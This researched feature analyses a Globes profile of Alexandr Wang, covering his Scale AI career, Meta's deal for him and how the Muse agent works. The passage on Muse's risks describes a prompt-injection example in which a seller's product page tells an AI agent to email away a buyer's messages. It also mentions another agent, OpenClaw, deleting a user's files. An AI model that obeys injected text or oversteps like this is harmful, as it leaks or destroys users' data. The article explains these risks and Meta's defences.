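# The Globes profile of Alexandr Wang, the billionaire leading Meta's Muse agent (October 2026)

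## What did Globes publish, and what does it claim?

Globes is a Hebrew-language business daily in Israel, with some 45,000 subscribers by its own count. On 10 October 2026 it published *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* ("The hipster billionaire behind Meta's successful AI agent"), a profile of Alexandr Wang. Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The agent in the title is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 as a personal assistant for consumers. Globes credits the profile to Meghan Bobrowsky and The Wall Street Journal and did not report the story itself.

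Wang joined Meta in June 2025 as the first person to hold his title, according to *Alexandr Wang*, Meta's short biography of him. He came from Scale AI, a supplier of data to AI developers that he co-founded in 2016. He now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds Meta's AI models and Muse.

An AI agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks through other software, such as email, calendars and shops, as well as answer questions. Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday. A chatbot can suggest a reply for the user to copy, correct and send. An agent with access to the user's mailbox and calendar can read the message, check whether Friday is free, and write and send the reply. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press used much the same contrast on the day Muse launched, in a report carried by ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI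 agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), but she wrote that an agent can "theoretically" handle the whole exchange.

Muse is an agent of this kind. People write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, as they would to a friend. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, published on the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) suggests thinking of it as a computer on Meta's servers that can control users' email, calendar or health information on command. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) defines it as an agent that does the work rather than only answering questions.

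Meta uses the name Muse for both an agent, Muse, and an AI model, Muse Spark, so praise for one does not necessarily apply to the other. The model is the trained system that produces the text and picks the next step, and Meta (2026) said at the launch that it powers the agent. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported the model's release in April 2026, which was MSL's first. The agent became available to download five months later.

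### A Wall Street Journal article in Hebrew

Globes published the profile online at 19:36 on a Saturday, in its section for global news and world markets. It labeled the piece "analysis and feature" and gave its length as 1,227 words. Globes credits the Journal beside Bobrowsky's name, and the site's menu has a standing section for Journal articles. The profile is therefore most likely a licensed translation, though the terms between the two papers are not known.

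A licensed translation is an article that one publisher translates and runs with the original publisher's permission, usually for a fee. In *Translation rights and licensing of online content* (2017), the copyright specialist Clare Painter described the ordinary case, in which someone asks to translate a publisher's material for a local market and the two sides negotiate a licence. The right to read or search a newspaper's articles does not include the right to translate them. Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, makes this explicit in at least one contract. Cision's *Dow Jones Content License Agreement* (2023), which covers people who work in public relations, lists translation as a restricted use. Globes would need a different contract to translate the Journal's articles.

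For the Journal's Japanese edition, an editorial team in Japan picks articles from the American edition, then translates and edits them, according to *The Wall Street Journal発*, a page where the Japanese business site Diamond Online publishes the translations. Globes may do it differently. In any such arrangement, though, the local desk chooses the stories and how to word them in its readers' language. It may also shorten them or give them new headlines, but it does not normally contact the sources again.

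If the profile gives a download figure or quotes an angry engineer, Bobrowsky obtained that material and the Journal's editors vouched for it. Globes is responsible for the translation, the decision to publish, and the headlines if its own editors wrote them, which the byline does not settle. In its ethics code, *Public Responsibility, Reliability, Fairness, and Integrity*, Globes undertakes to mark items that its staff did not create and to correct errors as soon as possible, with no exemption for translated articles. Globes would therefore also have to correct a mistake made by the Journal. Globes also promises to contact people before publishing something that could damage their reputation, but only the original reporter could sensibly do that here.

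The Globes profile and the Journal article therefore count as one source, so finding a claim about Wang in both does not corroborate it. Independent support has to come from separate reporting or from records such as app rankings, test results and company filings.

Globes also publishes its own reporting on the subject. Its reporter Asaf Gilad covered Muse on 23 September, in an article headlined with the question of whether the new assistant justified the jump in Meta's share price. Many papers mix translated articles with their own reporting, a practice described in the encyclopedia entry *Journalistic translation*.

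### The wording

The body of the profile was unavailable because the stored copy of the Globes page breaks off after the byline and photograph, and the Journal's own page was inaccessible. It is therefore unknown whom Bobrowsky interviewed, which figures she used or how far she qualified her judgements. Everything attributed to the profile here comes from the two headlines, the standfirst (the summary under the headline) and the publication details at the top of the Globes page.

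The "hipster" headline is the title of the web page, and it appears when someone shares the link. Globes placed a different headline above the article, "The meme-loving billionaire with a mullet behind Meta's successful AI app". The two differ mostly in how they describe Wang's taste and hair. Both describe him as a billionaire behind a successful product. The page title calls the product an "agent" and the article headline calls it an "app". The difference is small, but an app can succeed in the download charts without doing much as an agent.

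In the standfirst, Globes credits Wang with two achievements, saying he "shot Muse to the top of the ranking tables" and "brought Meta back into the AI race". It then concedes, "even if he stirred resentment along the way among the technology giant's employees". This wording presents the resentment as a side effect of success, though Bobrowsky's full 1,227-word article may weigh it differently.

Leaving aside the memes and the mullet, which are no test of anything, the headlines and standfirst contain five claims that evidence could support or undermine:

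1. Wang is the person behind Muse.
2. Muse is a success.
3. Wang drove Muse to the top of the charts.
4. Wang put Meta back in the AI race.
5. Wang caused resentment among Meta's employees.

The profile presents these claims together, but some could be true without the others. Muse could be a hit that people other than Wang built. Meta could have good models again but a weak product, or the reverse.

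### What would count as evidence

"Behind" is a loose word in Hebrew, as it is in English. It could mean that Wang had the idea for Muse, that he ran the team that built it, or only that he is the senior executive whose division released it. Useful evidence would include when work on the agent began, who designed it, and accounts from inside the company of who made the main decisions. At the launch, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described the product as built on models developed under Wang, which clearly ties him to the models but leaves open who designed the agent that runs on them. Axios also said that Muse had been in development for a long time, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had presented it as a key next step in a long manifesto shortly before the launch. If the project began before Wang arrived in June 2025, or was Zuckerberg's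 from the start, Wang would deserve less of the credit.

Success is harder to judge, partly because Globes ran the profile only 32 days after the launch. That is long enough to count downloads, but very little time to learn whether people keep using an agent after the novelty fades. Better measures would be the share of users who come back after several weeks, the number who give Muse access to their email or shopping, and how often it finishes what they ask it to do. Access matters more for an agent than for most apps, because without it an agent can only chat. Axios ended its launch report by asking whether ordinary consumers would hand over more and more of their personal data.

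Wang told Axios that most users should find Muse's free tier sufficient, while the paid tiers help cover the cost of computing. A large audience therefore may not be profitable, and a surge of free users could make the finances worse. Figures for paying subscribers, and for revenue against running costs, would help show whether Muse makes money. A rise in Meta's share price is evidence only of what investors expected.

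The claim about the charts is, for the most part, the easiest of the five to check, but Globes doesn't specify which charts it means. Its Hebrew phrase, *tavla'ot ha-dirug*, means "ranking tables". For an app, the natural reading is Apple's and Google's app rankings, which are based largely on recent downloads. Those rankings differ by country, category and day, so checking a claim about "the top" requires knowing all three. The phrase could also refer to the public leaderboards that rank AI models by test results, in which case the claim would be about Muse Spark and its successors rather than downloads.

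A chart can establish that Muse reached first place, but not that Wang sent it there. To judge his role, readers would need to know how much of the early demand came from the quality of the agent, and how much came from things Meta could have given almost any new app, such as free access and promotion inside Instagram or WhatsApp.

The claim that Wang brought Meta "back" into the AI race assumes that Meta had dropped out, or at least fallen well behind. There is some support for this. Meta's earlier Llama models had met with a middling response from users and in independent rankings, Ars Technica wrote in April 2026, and Muse Spark was a clean break from them. Checking the rest of the claim requires comparing how Meta's models under Wang did on tests run by outsiders with how the models OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had on the market in the same month did, because a score that would have led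 the field in the spring may be ordinary by the autumn. It would also help to know whether software developers, who can choose among many suppliers, paid for Meta's models. Downloads of the Muse app are weak evidence for any of this, because a company can have a popular app built on a second-rate model, particularly if it already reaches billions of people. One could argue, though, that the race that matters to Meta is the one for consumers, in which case the downloads would count.

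The claim of resentment depends more on testimony than the other claims do. The best evidence would be statements from employees under their own names, though people who still work at a company rarely make them. Internal messages would be nearly as good. Anonymous accounts are stronger evidence when several news organisations have gathered them separately than when each outlet is repeating the first. Resignations are ambiguous, since AI researchers also leave for higher pay or to start their own companies.

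The standfirst refers only to "employees", which could mean a few dozen researchers in one division or a large part of the workforce. The profile also attributes the resentment to Wang. That would be accurate if staff objected to his management, but not if they objected to the price Meta paid to bring him in or to a reorganisation that Zuckerberg ordered. Those decisions would not have been Wang's, even if staff mentioned him when they complained.

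## How did Wang become a billionaire, and why did Meta pay $14.3 billion to bring him in?

Wang made his fortune at Scale AI and was a billionaire on paper four years before he joined Meta.

Wang was born in January 1997 in Los Alamos, New Mexico. His parents, physicists from China, worked at the national laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, as did most of his friends' parents. *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025), published in Fortune magazine, traces his career through interviews with more than a dozen people close to him. Wang competed in national mathematics contests at school, spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and left at 19 to start a company.

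His co-founder was Lucy Guo, a product designer who had dropped out of Carnegie Mellon University. In the summer of 2016 the two joined Y Combinator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. They meant to build technology for a doctors' concierge service, but their adviser there recalled that they spent most of the summer working out what to make. They worked in an investor's pool house and slept on air mattresses, according to *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta’s AI dream team* (Goldman, 2025). They settled on data labelling, which means sorting and marking up examples so that an AI model can learn from them. Guo had set her phone to receive a text for each new request, and so many came in that it overheated and stopped working. To find more customers, the team went to a computer vision conference and took a laptop demonstration from booth to booth, according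 to Contrary Research, which publishes studies of start-ups.

Guo was the first chief executive. According to one of Goldman and Garfinkle's sources, she and Wang clashed over how each was doing their job, the board sided with him, and she left in 2018. Guo told them that she had agreed to give Wang the title and that it did not bother her.

### What Scale sold

Scale's first good customers were self-driving car companies, which had plenty of money and many pictures. A self-driving car has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag blowing across the road. No programmer can write a rule that covers every pedestrian in every light, so developers train a model on examples that people have already labeled.

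A car company films a street and sends the frames to workers, who draw a box around each object and label it with a name from the company's list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or debris. Often a second worker checks the boxes, because wrong labels train the model to make mistakes. The car company then runs the frames through its model, which predicts a label for each object. If the model predicts "debris" where the worker marked a pedestrian, the training software slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make "pedestrian" more likely next time. After millions of such corrections, the model can usually recognise a pedestrian in footage that nobody has labelled.

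Chatbots need a different kind of label. Their models first train on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and after that they can write fluently but aren't very useful. A worker then sees a question with two of the model's answers and marks the better one. For example, if someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the worker would choose an answer that recommends cold water and a mild detergent over one that recommends bleach, which ruins wool.

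The developer uses many thousands of such choices to train a separate model that scores answers. In the usual method, the gap between two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of two points means about 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Scale worked with OpenAI on some of the earliest experiments with it in 2019.

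OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all bought this sort of work. Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information in June 2025 that they had paid Scale and similar firms billions of dollars in a few years for people who could improve a model at anything from coding to writing good prose. Finding, testing and paying those people in dozens of countries is a business in itself, and few AI researchers want to run it. A lab could also buy from Scale without strengthening a competitor, since Scale did not build leading models of its own. Wang made this neutrality a selling point. He told Fortune in 2024 that nearly every major language model was built on Scale's data. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Scale's customers did include most of the big developers.

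Contractors did most of the labelling. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Scale had about 1,500 employees in June 2025. Its contractors numbered in the tens of thousands, and Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm was suing the company, put them at roughly 60,000. Many found their work through Remotasks, a platform Scale set up in 2017 and used heavily in Southeast Asia and Africa. Workers in the Philippines described late payments, and pay for some tasks fell below one US cent after the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. In 2022 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that Remotasks met the minimum standards of fair work on one of ten criteria.

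In the United States, the dispute was over wages and whether Scale should have treated these workers as employees rather than contractors. The Department of Labor opened an investigation in 2024 and closed it in May 2025. Goldman and Garfinkle give no finding, so the closure helps Scale's case a little but doesn't settle it, and two lawsuits were still pending when they wrote. More recent complaints come from better-qualified workers. Bech-Nielsen (2026), in *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere*, described a new report on how closely Scale monitors highly educated people who label data for it. Wang had stopped running the company more than a year earlier, but its platforms and reliance on contractors date from his time in charge.

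### The company's value and Wang's own

A start-up's valuation is the share price in its latest sale of stock multiplied by its total number of shares. This estimates what the whole company is worth, and a founder owns only part of it.

In 2021 investors valued Scale at $7.3 billion. Wang's stake of about 15% was worth just under $1.1 billion, which made him the world's youngest self-made billionaire at 24. Goldman and Garfinkle say he held the title only briefly. He could not have spent most of the money because it was in shares of a private company, which have no open market.

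In 2024 Amazon, Meta and others invested $1 billion in Scale at a valuation of $13.8 billion, according to *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal* (Paoli, 2025). By the following spring, Scale had announced a tender offer, which lets existing shareholders sell some of their shares, at a valuation of $25 billion. Meta's purchase in June 2025 raised the valuation to about $29 billion.

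Paoli put Wang's fortune at $3.6 billion in June 2025. Forbes had published the same estimate that April, before the Meta deal, so it probably excludes the deal. The estimate fits the tender offer, since 15% of $25 billion is $3.75 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Taps Scale’s ‘AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) reported that the Bloomberg Billionaires Index valued his cash and shares from the Meta deal at more than $5 billion on 16 June 2025. These are all outsiders' estimates, and they were more than a year old when Globes called him a billionaire, but he would still have been one unless he had lost most of the money. Guo, who had left seven years earlier, received $750 million from the same deal.

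### Llama 4 and a 44-minute call

Zuckerberg's trouble in the spring of 2025 was with Meta's own models; Meta had been buying data from Scale since 2019 and could get more without a takeover. Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, had done well, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept overtaking them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was supposed to close the gap, but many people in the industry called it a flop. Critics accused Meta of rushing the release and inflating its test results. Meta called the accusation about the tests "simply not true" and blamed early bugs for the uneven performance.

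Meta's models were far behind its competitors', and that matters more here than the accusations. Llama 4 failed to match the models of DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, according to *Can Scale AI and Alexandr Wang reignite Meta's AI efforts?*, an article published around the time of the deal. The largest version, Behemoth, was also a disappointment, and Meta trailed in reasoning, video and voice, according to Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*. By June, Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the original Llama paper to competitors.

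Zuckerberg and Wang described what happened next on Cheeky Pint, an interview podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), came out on 12 October 2026, the day Meta released its Muse Wonder model and two days after Globes published the profile. Witman (2026) retold their account for Fortune in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Wang was in a staff meeting in April 2025 when Zuckerberg asked him on WhatsApp whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembers that they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. In it, Wang said that a small number of very good people matters more than a large staff, an idea the two men call "talent density", and advised Zuckerberg to be willing to start again from scratch.

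In June 2025, a person familiar with the negotiations gave the reporters Goldman and Garfinkle a similar account, with more haggling. Zuckerberg got in touch in April, the person said, and began inviting Wang to his houses in Palo Alto and at Lake Tahoe. Wang at first declined to join Meta. He said he would leave his company only if its investors got an immediate and worthwhile return. The two men negotiated on and off through May, and Meta's offer grew from $5 billion to $14.3 billion. Wang's farewell memo to his staff supports the account of his reluctance, saying that leaving had at first seemed "unimaginable", but it is weak evidence because he was unlikely to tell them he had been eager to go.

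The accounts agree on the month, on who called whom and on the reason. Zuckerberg gave the same reason in September 2025, when he said in an interview for Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that Meta was not on the path it needed to be on, so he had decided to step back and build a new lab. Wang's advice was also reported at the time. As the deal was coming together, The Information wrote that Zuckerberg had increasingly been asking Wang how to fix Meta's AI. However, the length of the call and the contents of the memo come from the memories of two men who had a new model to promote that day.

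Wang was also one of several people Zuckerberg was courting, which is easy to forget in the podcast version. Meta reportedly held talks about buying Perplexity, an AI search company, and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It was also negotiating for a venture fund run by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Wang's memo may well have won Zuckerberg over, but he was already looking for people to rebuild the team and was ready to spend billions on them.

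Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wang's interview with the podcaster David Senra, reports him as saying that the deal took five or six weeks from the first call. That is quick for a purchase of this size. The companies announced the deal on 12 June 2025, six weeks after 1 May. A first call in April therefore fits only if it came at the very end of the month, or if Wang was counting to the day they agreed rather than to the announcement.

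In the same interview, Wang said he had told Zuckerberg before the deal that Meta would gain more than most companies from very capable AI. If AI could do people's chores, he argued, they would have more time for what they want to do, and much of that already happens on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

### What $14.3 billion bought

Meta paid for 49% of Scale, so the implied price of the whole company is a short sum:

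$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which implies a valuation of about $29 billion, more than twice the 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion. But part of the money was for Wang. At the tender offer's $25 billion valuation, 49% would have cost $12.25 billion, about $2 billion less than Meta paid. At the 2024 valuation, it would have cost under $6.8 billion, about $7.5 billion less. As a crude estimate, then, Meta paid between $2 billion and $7.5 billion for Wang's services and a closer tie to Scale. The lower end is more plausible because Scale had grown since 2024.

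Meta bought non-voting shares in Scale, left the company formally independent and hired Wang, its chief executive. Offering Wang only a salary would not have met his condition that his investors be paid. Buying all of Scale would have invited a long review by competition authorities, at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was already trying in court to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It would also have ended any pretence that Scale was neutral towards its other customers. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2024, as had Google with Character.AI, but Axios noted that regulators might still object to the Scale deal.

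The terms gave Wang an unusual incentive to stay at Meta. According to Goldman and Garfinkle's source, Meta's shares in Scale can later convert into another kind of share, at a rate of 1.5 if he leaves Meta. Suppose Scale has 100 shares and Meta holds 49. On a simple reading of the clause, Meta's 49 would become 73.5 out of a new total of 124.5. Its stake would rise to 59%, and everyone else's combined stake, including Wang's, would fall from 51% to 41%. Leaving would shrink what he and his old colleagues still held in Scale by about a fifth.

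Some observers thought Meta mainly wanted Scale's data and wanted to keep it from rivals. The theory has some support. Meta promised to spend at least $500 million a year with Scale for five years, and its executives had complained that their own AI teams lacked new ideas about data. Ryan Kolln, who runs the competing firm Appen, doubted the theory because a developer does better with several suppliers who are good at different things. The conversion clause also counts against the theory. Meta could have bought data under an ordinary contract, as it had for six years, and a buyer interested mainly in data would have had little reason to include a penalty for one man's departure.

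### Scale without Wang

Neutrality had been one of Scale's main attractions, and the sale damaged it at once. A lab that orders training data reveals which skills it is working on, what it counts as a good answer and where its model is weak. Palazzolo wrote that customers might fear Scale would pass such secrets to Meta. People at Scale seem to have foreseen this, since a source told Platformer before the announcement that the company expected to lose Google DeepMind and OpenAI (*Meta looks for an AI reset*). Reports that both planned to leave followed within days.

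In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 people, 14% of its staff, according to Global Finance's *How Scale AI Founder Wang Won Meta’s AI Crown*. By the end of August even its relationship with Meta was under strain, according to *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025). At least one of the executives Wang had taken with him had left Meta after two months. That autumn Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said in an interview that the company was "not captive to Meta" and still did business with all its customers, but he would not discuss any of them by name (Newsio, 2025).

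Scale did better than most people had predicted. It took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, called 2025 the best year in Scale's history. But the increase was at most $130 million, less than the $250 million that half a year of Meta's promised minimum spending would bring in. Depending on how much Meta was spending before the deal, Scale's sales to everyone else may have fallen.

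Under Jason Droege, who took over from Wang as interim chief executive, Scale moved money out of labelling and into building AI applications for large companies and governments. In July 2026 it hired Francis deSouza from Google Cloud as its permanent chief and expected applications to overtake data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026) reported that in early December Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that refines models for the big AI labs. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the labs that team has helped, so it is unclear how completely they ever left Scale. A company spokesman said that Scale was still investing in the business.

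No investor has publicly set a new price for Scale since Meta bought in. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) reported on 1 December that the latest confirmed valuation was still $29 billion. Wang remains chairman of Scale's board, so he chairs a company that sells to both his own division at Meta and that division's rivals.

### The doubts about him, and the new lab

Whether Wang could run an AI lab mattered more to Meta than Scale's fortunes. He had never trained a frontier model (one that competes with the best available), and he had always said he was not a researcher. In June 2025, The Information described him as a business person with technical skills and reported that some people in Silicon Valley looked down on his company's work. Researchers at Meta told Goldman and Garfinkle that their colleagues would not easily accept him as their leader.

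The doubt was reasonable. Training a large model takes months and an enormous amount of computing power, and the people in charge have to make expensive choices before they can see results, such as what data to use, how large to make the model and when to abandon a run that is going badly. Someone who has done it before has at least seen some of the ways it can go wrong. Wang had supplied data to people who trained these models, but he had seen the rest of the work only from outside.

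Few people, though, had Wang's view of the industry. At Scale, he dealt with many competing labs at once and knew what they were ordering and how much they would pay. Huet wrote in the Bloomberg article *Scale AI's Wang brings Meta deep industry connections* that Meta was buying the one person who knew what everyone else in AI was doing. Scale's other customers had begun to worry about this. It is unclear how much of that knowledge Wang could properly use, since a supplier normally owes its customers confidentiality.

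He was also well connected. He had shared a home with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, during the pandemic. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Wang and Friedman were among those approached to run the company temporarily, and both declined. Former colleagues called Wang a very good recruiter and a demanding manager. One recalled daily two-hour meetings at Scale in which the staff reviewed every customer account, which some of them did not enjoy.

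Wang thought inexperience could help. In a 2023 podcast he said there was a "huge premium to naivete", because newcomers who don't know why something is hard are more willing to try it. Alex Ren, an investor, similarly told Goldman that Meta had put scientists and product managers in charge of AI when it needed founders, as OpenAI had in Altman. Ren had friends on the new team, and many of Wang's other admirers had worked for him or knew him socially. Still, Meta's experienced researchers had just produced the disappointing Llama 4, so it made some sense to try a different sort of leader.

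On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced MSL and put Wang in charge of it, in an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. The job was larger than early reports of a team of about 50 people had suggested. According to a copy of the memo, *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*, MSL took in the groups that built Llama, the AI product teams, Meta's long-standing research lab FAIR, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Its stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence has no agreed definition beyond an AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

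Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub and an early investor in Scale, joined to lead MSL with Wang. So did Gross, who had been chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a company Meta had tried and failed to buy. About ten people came from Scale. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, some for pay packages rumoured to exceed $100 million. Ruoming Pang, who had run the team behind Apple's main AI models, was reportedly getting $200 million over four years.

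This list is some evidence that Wang could recruit, but at those prices a less persuasive person might have done nearly as well, and Zuckerberg was making many of the calls himself. The new team's work would be a better test. One Meta scientist outside the team told Goldman in July 2025 that if it made big leaps within six months, "everything can be justified". Those six months ended in about January 2026, and MSL released its first model in April.

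## What does Muse do, and what must a user trust it with?

Muse runs errands for people and takes on longer projects. Meta's launch announcement lists errands such as sending an email and booking travel, and more ambitious jobs such as selling a car for more money, lowering a bill, and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. To do these jobs, Muse can open a web browser, fill in forms and negotiate. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that it can also book bus tickets and restaurant tables. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and sends a message when something changes or when it needs approval.

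Muse also offers help without being asked. In Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for their dinner party, and remembers their friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. To do this, it must already have information about the user's saved videos, plans and friends, which is much more than a tool that only answered requests would need.

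At launch, Muse was available on iPhones and Android phones, on the web and through WhatsApp, and Meta promised support for its AI glasses. Users had to be at least 18, according to SecurityWeek. Muse became available in Canada on 18 September, after the United States, as Blake (2026) reported in *You Can Now Download Meta’s Muse AI for iPad in Canada*. A Mac app was out by 21 September, and the iPad version came out on 7 October, three days before Globes published its profile of Wang.

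Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. The subscriptions are for people who want Muse to do more, but Meta did not specify in the announcement how much work each tier allows. Muse carries no advertising, but Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring "commerce opportunities" that might bring in more revenue. If Meta took a commission on purchases, users would have reason to wonder whether it influenced Muse's choice of shop.

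### Buying a birthday present

A user might ask Muse in WhatsApp for a present for her sister that costs under $60 and arrives by next Friday. The message goes to a virtual machine, which is software on Meta's servers that behaves like a separate computer. Each user has one, and it holds the agent, the user's data and a web browser.

The AI model that picks each step runs outside this machine. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse sends limited data out when the model needs it. Sheasha is a software engineer and vice-president at MSL, so this is Meta's own description of its system. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for dangerous requests and attempts to trick the agent.

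Muse starts by reading. It may remember from an earlier conversation that the sister drinks a lot of tea. If the user has let it read her email, it can search for the sister's name and find a message from August in which the sister complains that she broke her teapot. Muse probably won't ask before searching, because the user has already given it permission to read her email.

Next, Muse opens its browser to look at teapots, and the user can watch. Everything Muse tries to send to the internet first goes through the Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same virtual machine but that Muse cannot override. The Sentinel can allow a request, block it or refer it to the user. Looking at a shop's web page is low-risk, so the Sentinel would normally allow it.

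If Muse finds a good teapot for $48, it must ask the user before buying it, because Meta treats a purchase as a sensitive action. If the user agrees, Link, a payment service from Stripe, issues a single-use card number. Neither Muse nor the shop receives the user's real card number. If the shop requires a login, the virtual machine can supply the user's password from secure storage without revealing it to Muse.

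Muse records the purchase in a log, where the user can see everything it has done and plans to do. On eligible purchases, Link also covers lost and damaged goods and later price drops, and provides free returns. Muse should ask the user again before emailing the sister to find out when she will be at home.

The user approved a teapot and a price, but she did not separately approve the search through her sister's emails. She may never learn which emails Muse read unless she looks at the log.

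### Connectors and memory

Muse reached the user's email in this example through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another service once the user gives permission. The first connectors covered email, Instagram and Facebook, among other things. Meta built them with the companies that run the services, using their APIs, the official channels through which one program can use another. Meta also wrote detailed instructions for Muse on using each service well. Sheasha mentions cars and homes as other systems that people might connect.

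The list is open-ended, because Muse can write its own connector for any other service with an API. It can also use many websites through its browser, as a person would. Muse's reach therefore depends mostly on how much its user connects.

A user can let Muse read email but not send it, and can limit its access to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. The user can also disconnect a service at any point.

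Muse keeps information from one task to the next, including details the user mentioned only once, and uses it later without a reminder. The user can tell Muse to forget specific things, but she first has to remember mentioning them or notice Muse using them.

Meta added more connectors along with the iPad app. Hall (2026), in *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app*, reproduces the release notes, which are mostly about small businesses. The additions include:

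- Asana, for tracking tasks, and Zoom, for video calls
- Canva and Figma, for design
- Dropbox, for storing files
- QuickBooks, for bookkeeping
- GitHub, for software code
- Klaviyo, for marketing by email
- Granola and Notion, for notes and documents
- the accounts through which businesses buy advertising from Meta

According to the notes, owners can give Muse a business goal, such as finding new customers. Muse can then plan marketing, prepare client pitches and create product pages, all with the owner's approval. The app needs iPadOS 18 or later. *Meta's Muse AI agent app comes to iPad* (Hardy, 2026) describes it as the tablet version of an agent that had reached the iPhone and the Mac only weeks before. The connectors are a larger change, because a shop's QuickBooks and Klaviyo accounts also hold information about its customers, while a household's inbox mostly concerns the household.

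### What the access exposes

Email is probably the most sensitive thing most people will connect to Muse. An inbox contains messages from banks, doctors, employers and former partners. It also gives access to other accounts, because many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Read-only access is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, since an intruder who can read that link may be able to take over an account without sending any email.

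A connected Dropbox may hold photos of children, passports and the inside of the house, and photo files often record when and where they were taken. With a logged-in account, Muse can act as the user, and someone who receives a message may not know that an agent wrote it. Link's single-use card number protects the user's real card from thieves, but it doesn't stop Muse from ordering the wrong item. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* made the same point about forms and purchases in general, and said the Sentinel is what keeps a useful assistant from making "a very fast mistake".

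Other agents had already made such mistakes. Axios recalled that OpenClaw, an agent not made by Meta, deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, a Meta employee who had given it access to her email. Sheasha writes that Meta's staff handed over their own inboxes and calendars while testing Muse, and that this "didn't always work out as planned". He expects Muse to keep making mistakes, though fewer and less harmful ones than it would without the safety systems.

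An outsider can also cause a mistake on purpose. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts instructions for the agent into material that it will read, such as an email or a web page. A dishonest teapot seller might add a line to a product page telling any AI agent to send the buyer's recent emails to a certain address. A person would ignore or report the line, but a language model receives both the user's request and the seller's page as text, and it may follow the seller's instruction.

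Meta trained its model to detect such attacks, but it doesn't rely on the training. Sheasha writes that the company designed the system assuming Muse may be under attack. If the seller's line worked on Muse, the Sentinel should still stop the emails from leaving or prompt the user about them. This design is sensible because an attacker has to get past two systems. It is weakest where a harmful request resembles an ordinary one. People often forward emails to strangers, and the Sentinel may have no way to tell whether this user wants to.

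The decision then falls to the user, who may not be paying attention. Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who must approve every small action start to do so by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Users are more likely to consider each request properly this way, but they also depend heavily on Meta's judgement of what counts as sensitive.

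Meta also pays outsiders to report flaws, through a bug bounty that it opened to anyone on launch day. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of the second reward suggests that Meta doesn't think it has solved prompt injection.

### Trusting Meta itself

The user also has to trust Meta, which runs the servers. Meta earns most of its money from advertising targeted using what it knows about people, and Muse may learn more about a person than Facebook ever has. The National (2026), a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called Muse safe, secure and private and said that users control what it can access. The paper noted that critics had faulted Meta's earlier products on safety, security and privacy.

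Meta promises to keep users' conversations with Muse, and the data on their virtual machines, out of its advertising systems. As The Next Web pointed out, this is a policy that Meta could revoke. The product's design doesn't prevent the sharing. Still, the promise is specific and public, and regulators already watch Meta closely, so breaking it quietly would be a serious risk for the company.

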